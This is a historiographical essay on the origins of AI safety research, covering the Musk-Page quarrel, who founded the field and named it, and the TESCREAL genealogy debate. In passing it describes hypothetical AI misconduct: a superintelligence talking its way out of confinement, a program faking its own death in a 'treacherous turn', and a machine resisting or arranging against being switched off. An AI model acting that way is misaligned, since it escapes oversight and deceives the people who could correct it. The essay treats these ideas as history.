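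The earliest detailed account in print is by Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who was also a guest at the party where they argued. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) describes a debate that began after cocktails and went on into the early hours, while a growing circle of guests listened. Page argued that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that if people let digital minds be free, the outcome is almost certain to be good. Musk kept asking how Page could be so confident. Tegmark writes that Page "at times" accused Musk of being "specieist". Musk had made his gift to the institute only six months before the party, so Tegmark was not a neutral witness. But he describes Page with respect, and he does not connect the quarrel with OpenAI.

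The main accounts differ on the date and even on the word:

| Account | Published | Date of the quarrel | Word | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | 2017 | 18 July 2015 | specieist | His own memory |
| Isaacson | September 2023 | Musk's 2013 birthday party | specist | Not stated, probably Musk |
| Metz and colleagues | December 2023 | Musk's birthday party, July 2015 | specieist | Not stated, but they spoke to two guests |
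| Roytburg | April 2026 | A meeting in 2015 | specieist | Musk's testimony |

The quarrel more likely took place in 2015, since Tegmark gives an exact day and Metz and colleagues agree with him on the month. Page also said in 2014 that he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity, which would be odd if they had already fallen out (Fortune, September 2023). There may also have been more than one quarrel. Musk has said that the talks about AI safety took place at Page's house (Fortune, November 2023), and Isaacson may have placed a remark from one evening in his account of another. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which relays a Wall Street Journal essay, wrongly dates Tegmark's conversation to 2017, the year his book came out.

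The date affects what the insult can explain. In Isaacson's account, Musk quarrels with Page in 2013, learns at the end of that year that Google is about to buy DeepMind, and tries to stop the sale. If the quarrel happened in July 2015, it came a year and a half after the sale. By then Musk had also given money to the Future of Life Institute and warned President Obama about AI, and Altman had proposed an AI lab to him in emails that the lawsuit later made public. In that case, the insult can't have given Musk his fear of AI or the first idea for OpenAI. It could still have made him more determined, since he and the other founders did not announce OpenAI until December.

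The dozen or so articles in which Page calls Musk a speciesist rest on very few witnesses. The trial reports all repeat Musk's testimony. Isaacson's version probably comes from Musk too, since TechCrunch's *At his OpenAI trial, Musk relitigates an old friendship* (2026) says Musk had told him the story. Metz and colleagues cite two unnamed guests, one of whom could be Tegmark. Their article has Page describing a "digital utopia" and shares Tegmark's unusual spelling, "specieist", so they may well have used his book. Roytburg then defines the word in almost the same terms as they do.

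Suppose a witness is ten times more likely to report the insult if Page said it than if he didn't. Two independent witnesses would multiply the odds that he said it by a hundred, while two articles based on the same witness would multiply them by only ten, as one article would. There are two named witnesses, Musk and Tegmark, and perhaps one or two more. Musk and Tegmark knew each other well, so their accounts may not be fully independent, but the accounts together still make it probable that Page used the word, particularly as Tegmark published his years before Musk sued anyone. Musk is the only source for the claim that OpenAI exists because of the insult.

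Musk also had reasons to tell the story when he did. He told it to the television host Tucker Carlson in April 2023, while he was setting up xAI, a competitor to OpenAI. The Christian Post quotes him as saying that "there were witnesses", and Business Insider reports that he called the insult "the last straw". In court, the story supported his argument that he had founded OpenAI as a charity to protect the public from Google. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) called the story "oft-told". A Courthouse News reporter noticed that Musk spoke in a monotone for most of his testimony and was most animated when recounting his conversations with Page.

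This story seems to have become starker with retelling, and people who tell a story many times often come to remember the telling better than the event. In Tegmark's version, Page expects a good outcome. In the version by Metz and colleagues, he expects many kinds of intelligence to compete and the best to win. Musk testified that he had asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page "said that would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives", as quoted in Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026). Musk may have been describing a different conversation, or Tegmark may have softened the views of a man he admired. Testifying under oath made it riskier for Musk to lie, but it didn't make his memory of a conversation more than ten years earlier any more accurate.

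Musk's accounts of how his friendship with Page ended don't quite match either. He told Carlson that the insult was the last straw. In court he said that after he recruited Sutskever from Google, Page refused to speak to him again. Both could be true, since Musk may have lost patience with Page in July, months before Page broke with him in December.

Page has not given his own account, and TechCrunch noted at the time of the trial that he had not commented. Everything known about his side of the argument comes from Musk, Musk's guests and journalists who spoke to them. Page might deny using the word, or say he was teasing a friend. Teasing is possible, since Metz and colleagues report that many of the listeners were amused. They also report that there were more than 30 guests. Few if any besides Musk and Tegmark have described that night under their own names, and an oral historian could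 still ask the others.

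## Histories written by participants, and who founded the field

People who worked in AI safety have also written its history themselves. In 2012 Muehlhauser posted his timeline of early arguments on LessWrong. Burden and colleagues, including Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone, wrote their 2023 chapter for an introductory book on existential risk. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is what Sandberg called an epitaph for Bostrom's institute (FHI), which closed that April. *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* (Yudkowsky, 2017) collects Yudkowsky's 2008 blog posts about his own early mistakes.

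| History | Period | Purpose | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muehlhauser | 1863 to 1993 | To list each new argument about catastrophic AI | Papers, books and fiction |
| Burden and colleagues | Mostly 1950 to 2022 | To introduce the subject and call for more research | Papers, MIRI documents and forum posts |
| Sandberg | 2005 to 2024 | To record FHI's work and advise anyone who wants to start another | Memory, colleagues' comments, archived web pages and photographs |
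| Yudkowsky | His childhood to the early 2000s | To show how a person comes to hold irrational beliefs | Memory and his own old writings |

### Muehlhauser and his readers

Muehlhauser's thirteen entries begin with an 1863 essay in which Butler urged people to destroy every machine. They end with a 1993 article by Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, who argued that nobody could keep a superintelligence confined, because a mind that thought a million times faster than the people confining it would talk its way out. Muehlhauser concluded that such ideas had not appeared "all at once in the minds of a Few Great Men" but had developed over decades as they passed from person to person. His entries support the claim of gradual development better than the claim that the ideas were passed on, because they show who wrote what in which year but seldom that one writer had read another.

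Wei Dai doubted that the timeline had been a good use of Muehlhauser's time. Few LessWrong readers studied history for its own sake, he wrote, and knowing who first had an idea would not help them decide what to do next. Muehlhauser replied that his assistants had done most of the work. He thought an accurate history could "reduce unwarranted hero worship" and show how often people reach the same conclusion independently. He had also hoped to find a good idea he didn't already know, but had found none. A week later, in the same discussion, Dai announced his copy of the Extropians archive, which has probably been more useful to historians than the timeline.

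The timeline only partly corrects hero worship because it stops in 1993, when Yudkowsky was about fourteen and Bostrom had published nothing on the subject. Muehlhauser left the later years for another post, explaining that new ideas came much faster after that. The timeline can therefore show that both men had predecessors, but not how much they added.

Another reader complained that Muehlhauser had cherry-picked by leaving out the many qualified people who doubted the danger. Muehlhauser asked who had criticised these ideas before 1993. The reader answered that nobody bothers to criticise an idea until it becomes popular. That is probably true, so a list of arguments for worry will leave out everyone who heard one and dismissed it without writing a reply.

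The omission of Wiener is more surprising, because his 1960 article appeared in *Science* and Muehlhauser was looking for such warnings with paid help. If Muehlhauser, who headed the Singularity Institute, missed Wiener, the institute's staff were probably not building on Wiener's work, though this is weak evidence. Burden and colleagues don't name Wiener in their main text either. *Timeline of AI safety*, a later chronology, includes him and records that in 2013 a writer named Jonah Sinick pointed out the similarity between Wiener's concerns and Yudkowsky's.

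Muehlhauser also described older works in newer terms. In Jack Williamson's 1947 story *With Folded Hands*, robots with orders "to serve and obey and guard men from harm" interfere with everything people do and lobotomise those who resist. Muehlhauser classed this as "perverse instantiation", a term from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which was published two years later. He described a 1977 novel about a computer program that fakes its own death as an early case of Bostrom's "treacherous turn". The similarities are real, but the labels make it look as if the novelists had been working on Bostrom's ideas.

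Later compilers reused much of Muehlhauser's selection. *Timeline of AI safety* repeats his description of a 1977 novel almost word for word. *History of AI Risk Thought*, a reference page by pedrochaves on the Alignment Forum, summarises his series. A historian who finds the same names in all three should count them as one selection.

### Histories of a discipline, an institute and a mind

Burden and colleagues divide the history into three eras: speculation before 2000, more formal reasoning up to *Superintelligence* in 2014, and a broader field with more experiments since then. They credit Bostrom alone with the paperclip example, although Yudkowsky used it publicly first.

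Burden and colleagues give critics more room than Muehlhauser did. For instance, they report an objection by Ben Garfinkel, an FHI researcher, to the argument that most possible designs for an advanced AI would make it seek power. Garfinkel points out that most possible combinations of open and closed windows on an aeroplane leave at least one open, but engineers do not pick a combination at random. Burden and colleagues find this reasonable, but conclude that every objection they consider leaves the case for existential risk at least plausible. They add that such scrutiny has strengthened the case, and they end by urging readers to redouble their efforts. The objections may well be weak, but this conclusion is what one would expect from people who work on the problem.

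Sandberg is more open about his position. He warns that his report "will not be unbiased, nor complete" and suggests reading it as an oral history, though it contains no recorded interviews. Its best evidence doesn't depend on his memory. He used the Wayback Machine to trace how FHI described itself from 2005 onwards, and he calls the 2011 description, "the leading research centre looking at big-picture questions for human civilization", boastful.

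Sandberg is less careful about credit. He lists "existential risks" and "astronomical waste" among the concepts "originally invented at FHI". The second is Bostrom's argument that every delay in settling space wastes enormous potential value, but that extinction would waste far more. FHI opened in 2005, but Sandberg's own footnotes date Bostrom's papers on the two ideas to 2002 and 2003, and elsewhere in the report he calls the later one "pre-FHI".

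Sandberg blames FHI's closure on "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped FHI from raising money and hiring in 2020, and in late 2023 it announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. One administrator counted 308 emails to get a single small grant paid into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. Sandberg admits that FHI neglected university politics and made "serious missteps" in dealing with the rest of Oxford, but he doesn't say what they were. He also leaves out Bostrom's 1996 email and the university's investigation, which ended a few months before the contract announcement. The email became public more than two years after the freeze began, so it can't explain the freeze, but it might have influenced the decision not to renew contracts. Only the faculty could say whether it did, and Sandberg does not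 give the faculty's side. The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate, but his institute couldn't survive* repeated Sandberg's explanation, with attribution, when FHI closed.

Sandberg's account of FHI's origins also omits that he and Bostrom had both belonged to the Extropians. Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a magazine article for which Bostrom gave an interview, mentions this. Sandberg's report begins with James Martin, the donor, and the Oxford ethics centre that housed FHI in its early years. Whether the Extropian connection matters is part of the dispute over mainstream and fringe origins.

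Yudkowsky introduces his series, which includes a post titled *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, as an illustration of "the dynamics of irrational belief", with himself as the example. He recalls first wanting to build a superintelligence as fast as possible, because he assumed that a mind so intelligent would work out what was right and do it. He later decided that this could have killed everyone. His January 2000 plan for superhuman AI and the Singularity Institute's early tax forms both confirm the early ambition. Burden and colleagues add that he considers most of his work from before 2002 obsolete.

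People seldom invent embarrassing mistakes, so confessions are usually good evidence. Yudkowsky's confession is also slightly flattering to him, because he finds and corrects the error himself. It is a history of his own beliefs and a poor guide to what his colleagues and donors contributed.

### The case for Yudkowsky and the case for many founders

The clearest statements that Yudkowsky founded the field come from people who publish or employ him. He wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. On its first web page for the book, Penguin called Yudkowsky "the founder of the field of AI alignment research", but its current page calls him "a founding researcher". MIRI uses the same phrase on its staff page, and Hachette, his American publisher, calls him "one of the founding researchers". An author's note in TIME describes him as "widely regarded as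 a founder of the field". Authors and their employers often supply such notes, so these five may reflect a single opinion. When MIRI published the debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson as a book in 2013, it described Yudkowsky only as "the foremost researcher on Friendly AI and recursive self-improvement".

A better argument for crediting Yudkowsky with founding the field is that he worked on the problem for a living from about 2000, when hardly anyone else did. This argument doesn't depend on how good his forecasts were, since a person can found a field and be wrong about its subject.

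The other view is that the field had many founders, who made different contributions and in several cases worked together. Good described the intelligence explosion and asked how people could control its result. Bostrom founded an institute at Oxford that studied the subject, and he wrote a bestselling book about it. Legg discussed the dangers of superintelligence in his 2008 doctoral thesis and then co-founded DeepMind. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued the same year that an AI with almost any goal would tend to protect itself and acquire resources, because both help with most goals. Russell brought the problem to established AI researchers. Amodei and Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI, found ways to study parts of it through experiments on real systems.

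The choice between these views depends on what a founder is supposed to have done.

### Five tests of a founder

If the founder is whoever first stated the problem, it is no one now alive. Butler worried in 1863 that machines would replace people, and in 1951 Turing expected them to take control, but neither asked what goals to give them. Burden and colleagues date the idea of an intelligence explosion to Good's 1965 paper. Muehlhauser found it in a 1959 paper, where Good adds that the outcome might be utopia or extermination, and that the important thing is to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". Good thus stated the alignment problem a year before Wiener's article, which developed it at greater length. In 2016 Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe credited Wiener with having stated it clearly.

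Good went further in 1970. He considered the suggestion that people could switch the machine off, and replied that it might recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and choose older men who would not mind losing their jobs. It could then replace them with robots. Few later writers on superintelligence seem to have cited this paper before 2012, so Good's claim to have started the field is much weaker than his excellent claim to priority.

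If founding the field means setting up its first organisation, the evidence favours Yudkowsky. In the same 1970 paper, Good called for an association to study the problem and hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980, but Muehlhauser records no sign that anyone started one. Yudkowsky and two others founded the Singularity Institute thirty years later. His claim needs some qualification, because the institute was set up to build a superintelligence and did not put the word "safe" in its mission until 2007, two years after FHI opened. It still holds, because the mission always said that the AI should be "Friendly".

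Yudkowsky also has the stronger claim to the first sustained research programme, partly because of Sandberg's account. Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001 and *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* in 2004. The second proposed that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. FHI, by contrast, spent its first years largely on the ethics of human enhancement, such as the use of drugs that improve memory. According to Sandberg, AI became central there only after 2009, when Bostrom began a book on existential risk and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. This date is easy to believe because Sandberg had every reason to give an earlier one. FHI hired its first two technical researchers on AI, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012.

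Some academics had a different programme, machine ethics, which studies how to make machines behave morally. The main American association for AI held a symposium on it in 2005, and Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen published *Moral Machines* in 2008. *Timeline of AI safety* lists both, but Burden and colleagues mention neither. Machine ethicists started later than Yudkowsky and mostly had less powerful machines in mind, but they were working on a closely related question in ordinary academic venues. Anyone who thinks a research programme needs peer review would give more weight to them and to Omohundro, who presented his argument at an academic conference in 2008.

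If founding the field means winning acceptance for it among machine learning researchers, the founders are a group that includes Russell, Amodei and their colleagues. Sandberg recalls that AI practitioners doubted there was "any real science to AI safety", and that FHI's members responded by publishing at AI conferences. In 2016 Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind presented a paper on how people could interrupt a learning system without teaching it to avoid interruption. Yudkowsky had co-written a related paper with Soares, Armstrong and Benja Fallenstein the year before, but it was for a workshop, and workshops accept work that most of a field ignores. Russell had a standing among AI researchers that neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom had. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei wrote with Christiano and four others in 2016, gave those researchers problems they could work on without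 first accepting an argument about extinction. In 2017 Christiano, Legg, Amodei and others showed how to train an AI on people's choices between pairs of its actions, and OpenAI later used a version of the method to train ChatGPT.

Nobody seems to have counted who recruited the most people. Yudkowsky is a plausible answer for the years before 2014, because so many of MIRI's staff came through LessWrong. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* then reached people who had never heard of the site. FHI also supplied researchers to other organisations. It had about 40 staff at its peak, but it offered an extension to only about 30 per cent of its hires when their first contracts ended, and in 2021 its largest team left Oxford to become the Centre for the Governance of AI. A survey could ask researchers what drew them in, but memory would again be a problem. So would double counting, because someone who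 read LessWrong, then *Superintelligence*, and then took a job on Amodei's team at OpenAI could be counted three times.

Penguin's second wording was therefore better than its first. Yudkowsky was a founder of alignment research by any reasonable definition, but he was "the founder" only if founding the field means opening its first institute or running its first long programme, and he co-founded the institute with two other people.

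### Who coined the names?

Whoever names a field tends to get some credit for founding it. "AI safety" and "AI alignment" are both made up of ordinary words, so a historian has to distinguish the first person to use each phrase from the people who made it the name of a field.

*“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* dates the terms "alignment" and "safety" to about 2015. At first, "alignment" meant the problem of stopping a superintelligence with the wrong goals from killing everyone. Some people worried about extinction later tried a third name, "AI existential safety". These dates come from one participant's memory of when the terms caught on, so they do not show who first used either term.

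Interviewers often credit the term "AI safety" to Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering*, which he presented in 2011, argued that researchers should try to prove machines safe instead of giving them human ethics. His use of the term is close to the present sense and earlier than 2015. It may not be the first, since nobody seems to have published a search of the old email lists for the phrase. Sandberg calls Armstrong and Dewey "technical AI safety researchers", but he was writing in 2024. The advertisements for their jobs would be better evidence of what FHI called the work at the time. In 2012 Muehlhauser was still writing about "AI risk".

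Russell and MIRI have competing claims to the word "alignment". In November 2014 Russell wrote online that AI researchers should aim for intelligence "provably aligned with human values". About a month later, Soares and Fallenstein published MIRI's research agenda under the title *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. Russell and MIRI's staff knew one another, so either could have taken the word from the other in conversation, and the dates are too close together to tell which did. *Timeline of AI safety* lists a 1979 discussion by the physicist and computer scientist Edward Fredkin of how to align machines' goals with people's, but "align" is the compiler's word and may not be Fredkin's. The definition most researchers now use is closer to one Christiano gave in 2018, under which an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants, so the word and its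 usual meaning probably come from different people.

### Why founder stories last

Journalists need someone to interview, and a story about one man is easier to write than one about a network. The Decoder's headline credited Bostrom with sparking a global debate, while Penguin's first page credited Yudkowsky's 2023 article in TIME with most of the "current concern and discussion" about extinction. The two claims can't both be wholly true, but each suits an article or advertisement about one man.

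Having a founder also helps an institute raise money. Donors give to a small institute mainly because they have confidence in its people, so MIRI had a financial reason to call Yudkowsky the foremost researcher in his subject. In 2020, the year the faculty stopped it from raising funds, FHI similarly described itself as "unique" and "world-leading".

Critics also have a reason to name founders. When Vice reported Bostrom's 1996 email, it called him the "Father of Longtermism" in its headline, which turned a story about one man's email into a story about a whole movement. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Critics who can trace a field to one or two people can also argue against those people's characters or early writings, which is easier than answering hundreds of researchers who disagree with one another. Admirers and critics therefore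 both repeat the names Yudkowsky and Bostrom, but for opposite reasons.

Such stories leave out the donors. Brian and Sabine Atkins supported the Singularity Institute when Yudkowsky had no credentials and no track record. Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, were the main donors to the small field that followed, according to *Timeline of AI safety*. Martin gave FHI its first grant, for three years, and his Oxford school had provided about £1.3 million by 2012. Sandberg writes that academic funders prefer subjects with prestige and a clear discipline, and FHI had neither.

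They also leave out the administrators. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh managed FHI's office while helping set up CSER in Cambridge, and became CSER's first executive director. Bostrom told Sandberg that another administrator, Tanya Singh, had worked 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks at a time, and that even FHI's researchers probably didn't appreciate how much its administrators had done.

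## Tracing ideas through texts: mainstream science or fringe subculture

Historians can agree on who founded AI safety and still disagree about where the founders got their ideas. Those who trace the ideas to science, to transhumanism or to safety engineering can all cite texts as evidence, but the dates of those texts show only who wrote first.

A historian can look for four kinds of evidence that a later writer took an idea from an earlier one. A citation proves that the later writer knew the earlier work, though people also cite works they found after having the idea themselves. Personal contact proves only that the writer had a chance to pick up the idea. A shared argument is stronger evidence when its details are odd, because two people are unlikely to invent the same peculiar term or example, whereas anyone might think that a clever machine would be hard to control. Shared institutions,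 such as an employer, a journal or a donor, can explain how an unpopular idea kept its supporters.

*The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) applies the citation test to the related question of whether AI systems could deserve moral or legal protection. A keyword search of roughly 270 works found "transhumanism" in 15 of them and "effective altruism" in 7. Yet six of the seven references in a 2011 essay by Brian Tomasik, an effective altruist, were to people from those two movements. A movement can therefore be rarely mentioned in a literature and still account for most of the references in one essay.

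### Scientists who considered the danger

The scientific genealogy is well supported at the start, since Good knew Turing personally. After Good's papers there is little evidence of it until 2008, when Horvitz, as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel of leading AI researchers on the long-term future. AAAI asked them to address the "myths and potential realities" behind anxieties about AI and consider whether researchers needed guidelines.

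The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, the California conference centre where molecular biologists had discussed the dangers of altering genes in 1975. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, welcomed the symbolism but noted that the biologists had urgent decisions to make, while AI researchers openly called their own progress disappointing. One of the panel's three groups reviewed earlier writing on an "intelligence explosion". Horvitz knew the phrase was Good's, because he told a New York Times reporter about Good. The panellists were generally sceptical that such an explosion would happen, or that people would lose control of AI on a large scale, and the group suggested telling the public how unlikely these outcomes were. The panellists agreed that research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted a better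 definition of "intelligence explosion".

In 2009, leading scientists considered Good's idea and mostly rejected it. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and had struck people as alarmist. By then many AI researchers had changed their minds, which Selman thought was mainly because machines were finally beginning to see and hear. This history fits poorly with the claim that the worry passed from Turing to machine learning without ever leaving science. It also weakens the claim that transhumanists talked the scientists into it, since Selman mainly credited technical progress.

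Ideas did cross from one group to the other. Horvitz and Selman mention that some panellists saw growing urgency among non-experts, and cite as an example *The Singularity Is Near*, a book by the inventor and transhumanist Ray Kurzweil that was about to become a film. In his slides, Selman recommends "Friendly AI by design" and credits Russell, although "Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's term. Such an unusual term suggests borrowing, and Russell, its more respectable user, seems to have received the credit.

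The panel also led to a hundred-year study of AI, with a report every five years, which Horvitz persuaded Stanford to host in 2014. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the project to the panel and lists loss of control as one of eighteen topics. He suggests that research might calm such fears by showing that the feared outcomes are infeasible. The link from the panel to the study is scientific, but the study is much broader than AI safety and rather less worried in tone.

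### Safety engineering

One of Horvitz's examples comes from a different tradition, safety engineering, which studies accidents to prevent future ones. He cites China Airlines flight 006 to show that handing control between people and machines can be dangerous. In 1985 the Boeing 747's autopilot was compensating for a failed engine. When the captain switched the autopilot off, the aircraft rolled and fell about nine kilometres before the crew recovered.

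Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, distinguishes conventional safety science from concern about extinction. The conventional approach tries to keep risk below an acceptable threshold during a technology's normal use. Wang finds it in the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which calls for audits and protection against discrimination. California's SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024, was instead meant to prevent mass casualties and huge financial losses. Wang traces that concern to cybernetics and transhumanism, and notes that a model could meet either standard and fail the other.

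If Wang is right, the two traditions share little besides the word "safety". The engineers' method depends on knowing what a device is for and on learning from failures. Neither condition holds for Good's ultraintelligent machine, which could do anything and might leave no chance for a second attempt. Safety engineering therefore explains much of the field's current work, such as testing and verification, but not why anyone in 2000 feared a machine that nobody could yet build.

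### The Extropians' descendants

The transhumanist genealogy does offer an explanation. Its friendliest version is a seven-part series by Jon Evans, a novelist and technology columnist. In *Extropia's Children, Chapter 1*, Evans (2022) begins with Yudkowsky, a "teenage supergenius" who joined a mailing list in the 1990s. Evans says this "odd seed" led to effective altruism, the movement concerned with AI risk, several cults and Bitcoin. Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction later brought many readers to LessWrong. Evans finds all this bizarre, but he doesn't think it settles whether the danger is real. He takes up that question separately in *Extropia's Children, Chapter 7* (Evans, 2022), where he also asks whether other risks from AI deserve more worry.

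The Extropians mailing list explains how AI became one of effective altruism's main concerns much better than it explains how the movement began. The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, who helped to start it, drew on Peter Singer's 1972 argument that people in rich countries should give far more to relieve famine. The founders of GiveWell, which recommends charities, came from a hedge fund. None of them needed the list to get started, so it is too strong to say that the list "led to" effective altruism.

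Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres give the hostile version in a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*. Gebru is a computer scientist who studies bias in AI systems and founded the research institute DAIR. Torres is a philosopher and former longtermist, so the paper is partly a participant's account. They call their subject the TESCREAL bundle, after transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect a superhuman AI to transform the world, and cosmists hope to spread through the universe and re-engineer it. At a live Truthdig event in 2023, *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explained that the acronym began as shorthand, because the two had grown tired of listing every movement that Bostrom and others belonged to.

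Gebru and Torres start from AGI rather than AI safety. They ask, in an abstract reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, why so many researchers treat building AGI as an unquestioned goal. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises their answer. First-wave eugenicists, beginning with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, wanted people with traits they admired to have more children and people they called unfit to have fewer. Some of them later developed transhumanism, which aimed to surpass humanity rather than merely improve it. A second wave began when genetic engineering promised changes within a single generation. Gebru and Torres argue that the other movements in the bundle descend from transhumanism, share many members, and offer the same choice between utopia and apocalypse. They also find the eugenicists' prejudices still common in these movements. Their evidence includes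 a preoccupation with IQ and approving references to Charles Murray, an American political scientist notorious for his claims about race and intelligence. Billionaires sympathetic to the movements have given them tens of billions of dollars, and Gebru and Torres conclude that the bundle drives the race to build AGI.

Gebru and Torres end by arguing that nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, so researchers should build systems with defined purposes. They add that talk of extinction lets companies call themselves safety organisations while harming people now. The argument about testing does not depend on the history of eugenics. It also leads close to Yudkowsky's conclusion that nobody should build a superintelligence with present methods.

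The historical steps vary in strength, but the link between eugenics and transhumanism is real. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?* quotes More, the Extropians' leader, as expecting parents to "decide on the genetic constitution of their children" without an authoritarian government. Torres calls this "liberal eugenics", a name that some of its defenders also use. A parent's choice is very different from a state's order, though Torres thinks such a programme would restrict freedom in practice.

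Bostrom's early work supports the next step, from transhumanism to existential risk. His 2002 paper on existential risks sorts them partly by how they would stop humanity from becoming posthuman. One category covers futures in which people survive indefinitely but never become posthuman. A reader who doesn't care whether they do has little reason to count that as a catastrophe.

The claim of common descent is weaker for the rest of the bundle. At the Truthdig event Gebru said that the later movements, the "REAL" in the acronym, need not be transhumanist and are all united by a wish to maximise some kind of value. But utilitarians had that wish long before there were any eugenicists. The claim that eugenic ideals explain the pursuit of AGI is weaker still. AI researchers were trying to match human intelligence by the 1950s, more than thirty years before More organised the Extropians.

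Later writers have stretched Gebru and Torres's argument. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which is about anti-Blackness and AI, cites their paper for the roots of "the AI safety movement", but that paper is mainly about why people want to build AGI. Some of those people found the case for AI safety unconvincing, and some of the people most worried about AI want nobody to build AGI.

### Replies and answers

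James Hughes, a sociologist who heads the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a neuroscientist, replied in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They argue that Gebru and Torres connect people and ideas the way a conspiracy theory does, and overlook the progressive wing of each of these philosophies. They share some of the criticisms but fear that wholesale condemnation discourages the left from thinking about the future. They repeated their case in 2025 on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* Hughes has an interest in the dispute because he used to run the World Transhumanist Association.

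The charge of conspiracy is unfair. The overlap is publicly documented, and most of the seven labels have applied to Bostrom or Yudkowsky at some point. The objection about progressive wings is stronger, because it shows that the ideas don't have to lead to the politics that Gebru and Torres dislike. But Gebru and Torres had already conceded that many people working on AGI hold none of these views. Their claim is about who has money and influence, and a progressive wing with little of either doesn't refute it.

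Brennan grants more in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will lead to deaths, but both assume that human minds are nothing special, that AI will shape the future, and that descendants of humanity should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in voting and free speech would be obvious to a medieval peasant. But Brennan thinks it is a mistake to treat everyone who accepts one of these ideas as accepting all of them. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

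Torres answers this kind of objection by saying that the pessimists and the enthusiasts differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* quotes Torres calling effective altruists' and accelerationists' visions of the future "more or less identical". The two groups may hope for the same future, but their hopes predict their actions poorly, because someone who expects AGI to kill everyone will try to stop it, while someone who expects it to cure ageing will try to build it sooner.

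*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same method to the critics. It traces their talk of a secular religion to Christian arguments from the early and middle twentieth century about whether people can bring about the kingdom of God themselves. The post may be right about this ancestry. But if the critics' arguments are no weaker for having come from theologians, the same is true of longtermist arguments that came from the Extropians.

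### When origins matter

*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reports that some AI ethics researchers think the influence of these ideologies undermines the "moral and intellectual legitimacy" of alignment research. On its own, that inference is an example of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by its origin instead of the reasons for it. Galton developed the statistical methods of correlation and regression while studying heredity. Researchers now use both to measure discrimination by AI systems, and nobody thinks their results are wrong because a eugenicist developed the methods.

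Origins matter when people take a claim on trust. Few readers can check an argument about superintelligence, so many rely on someone else's estimate of the danger, and it is reasonable to ask how that person arrived at it. If a group would have believed in the danger whether or not it was real, the group's belief is no evidence for or against it. But a critic would have to show that the group would have believed in it regardless, and the disagreement between More and Yudkowsky makes that difficult.

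Tracing where people got an idea also shows whose agreement is independent evidence for it. Wiener and Good seem to have developed similar worries independently at about the same time, while many people later learned to fear AI from LessWrong, and many critics took the TESCREAL genealogy from Gebru and Torres.

The genealogy is more damaging to broad definitions of existential risk than to the simple prediction that a powerful AI could kill people. The broad definitions depend on values, since whether it would be a catastrophe for people to remain as they are depends almost entirely on one's hopes for humanity. Those hopes don't affect forecasts such as whether an AI would resist being switched off. Brennan makes the related point that someone who expects AI to cause extinction within thirty years will worry about AI more than climate change, whatever they think about people in the distant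 future.

### From Good to Bostrom

One lineage of ideas runs from Good through Vinge and the Extropians to Bostrom. It is a useful test case because it starts with a scientist, passes through a subculture and ends at Oxford.

In his 1993 article, Vinge quoted Good's account of the ultraintelligent machine and complained that Good hadn't followed it to its most disturbing consequences. But Vinge had described a similar runaway in the magazine *Omni* ten years earlier, so the quotation doesn't show where he got the idea. He taught computer science at a state university in San Diego and presented the article at a symposium that NASA sponsored, so he wasn't simply a fringe figure.

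The link from Vinge to the Extropians is strong. In 1998 Hanson edited a discussion of Vinge's idea for the Extropians' online magazine, and the contributors included More, Sandberg and Bostrom. That one document provides a citation, a shared subject and a shared institution. However, Vinge's article appeared while the Extropians' list was private, so its members' first reactions to it are mostly unknown.

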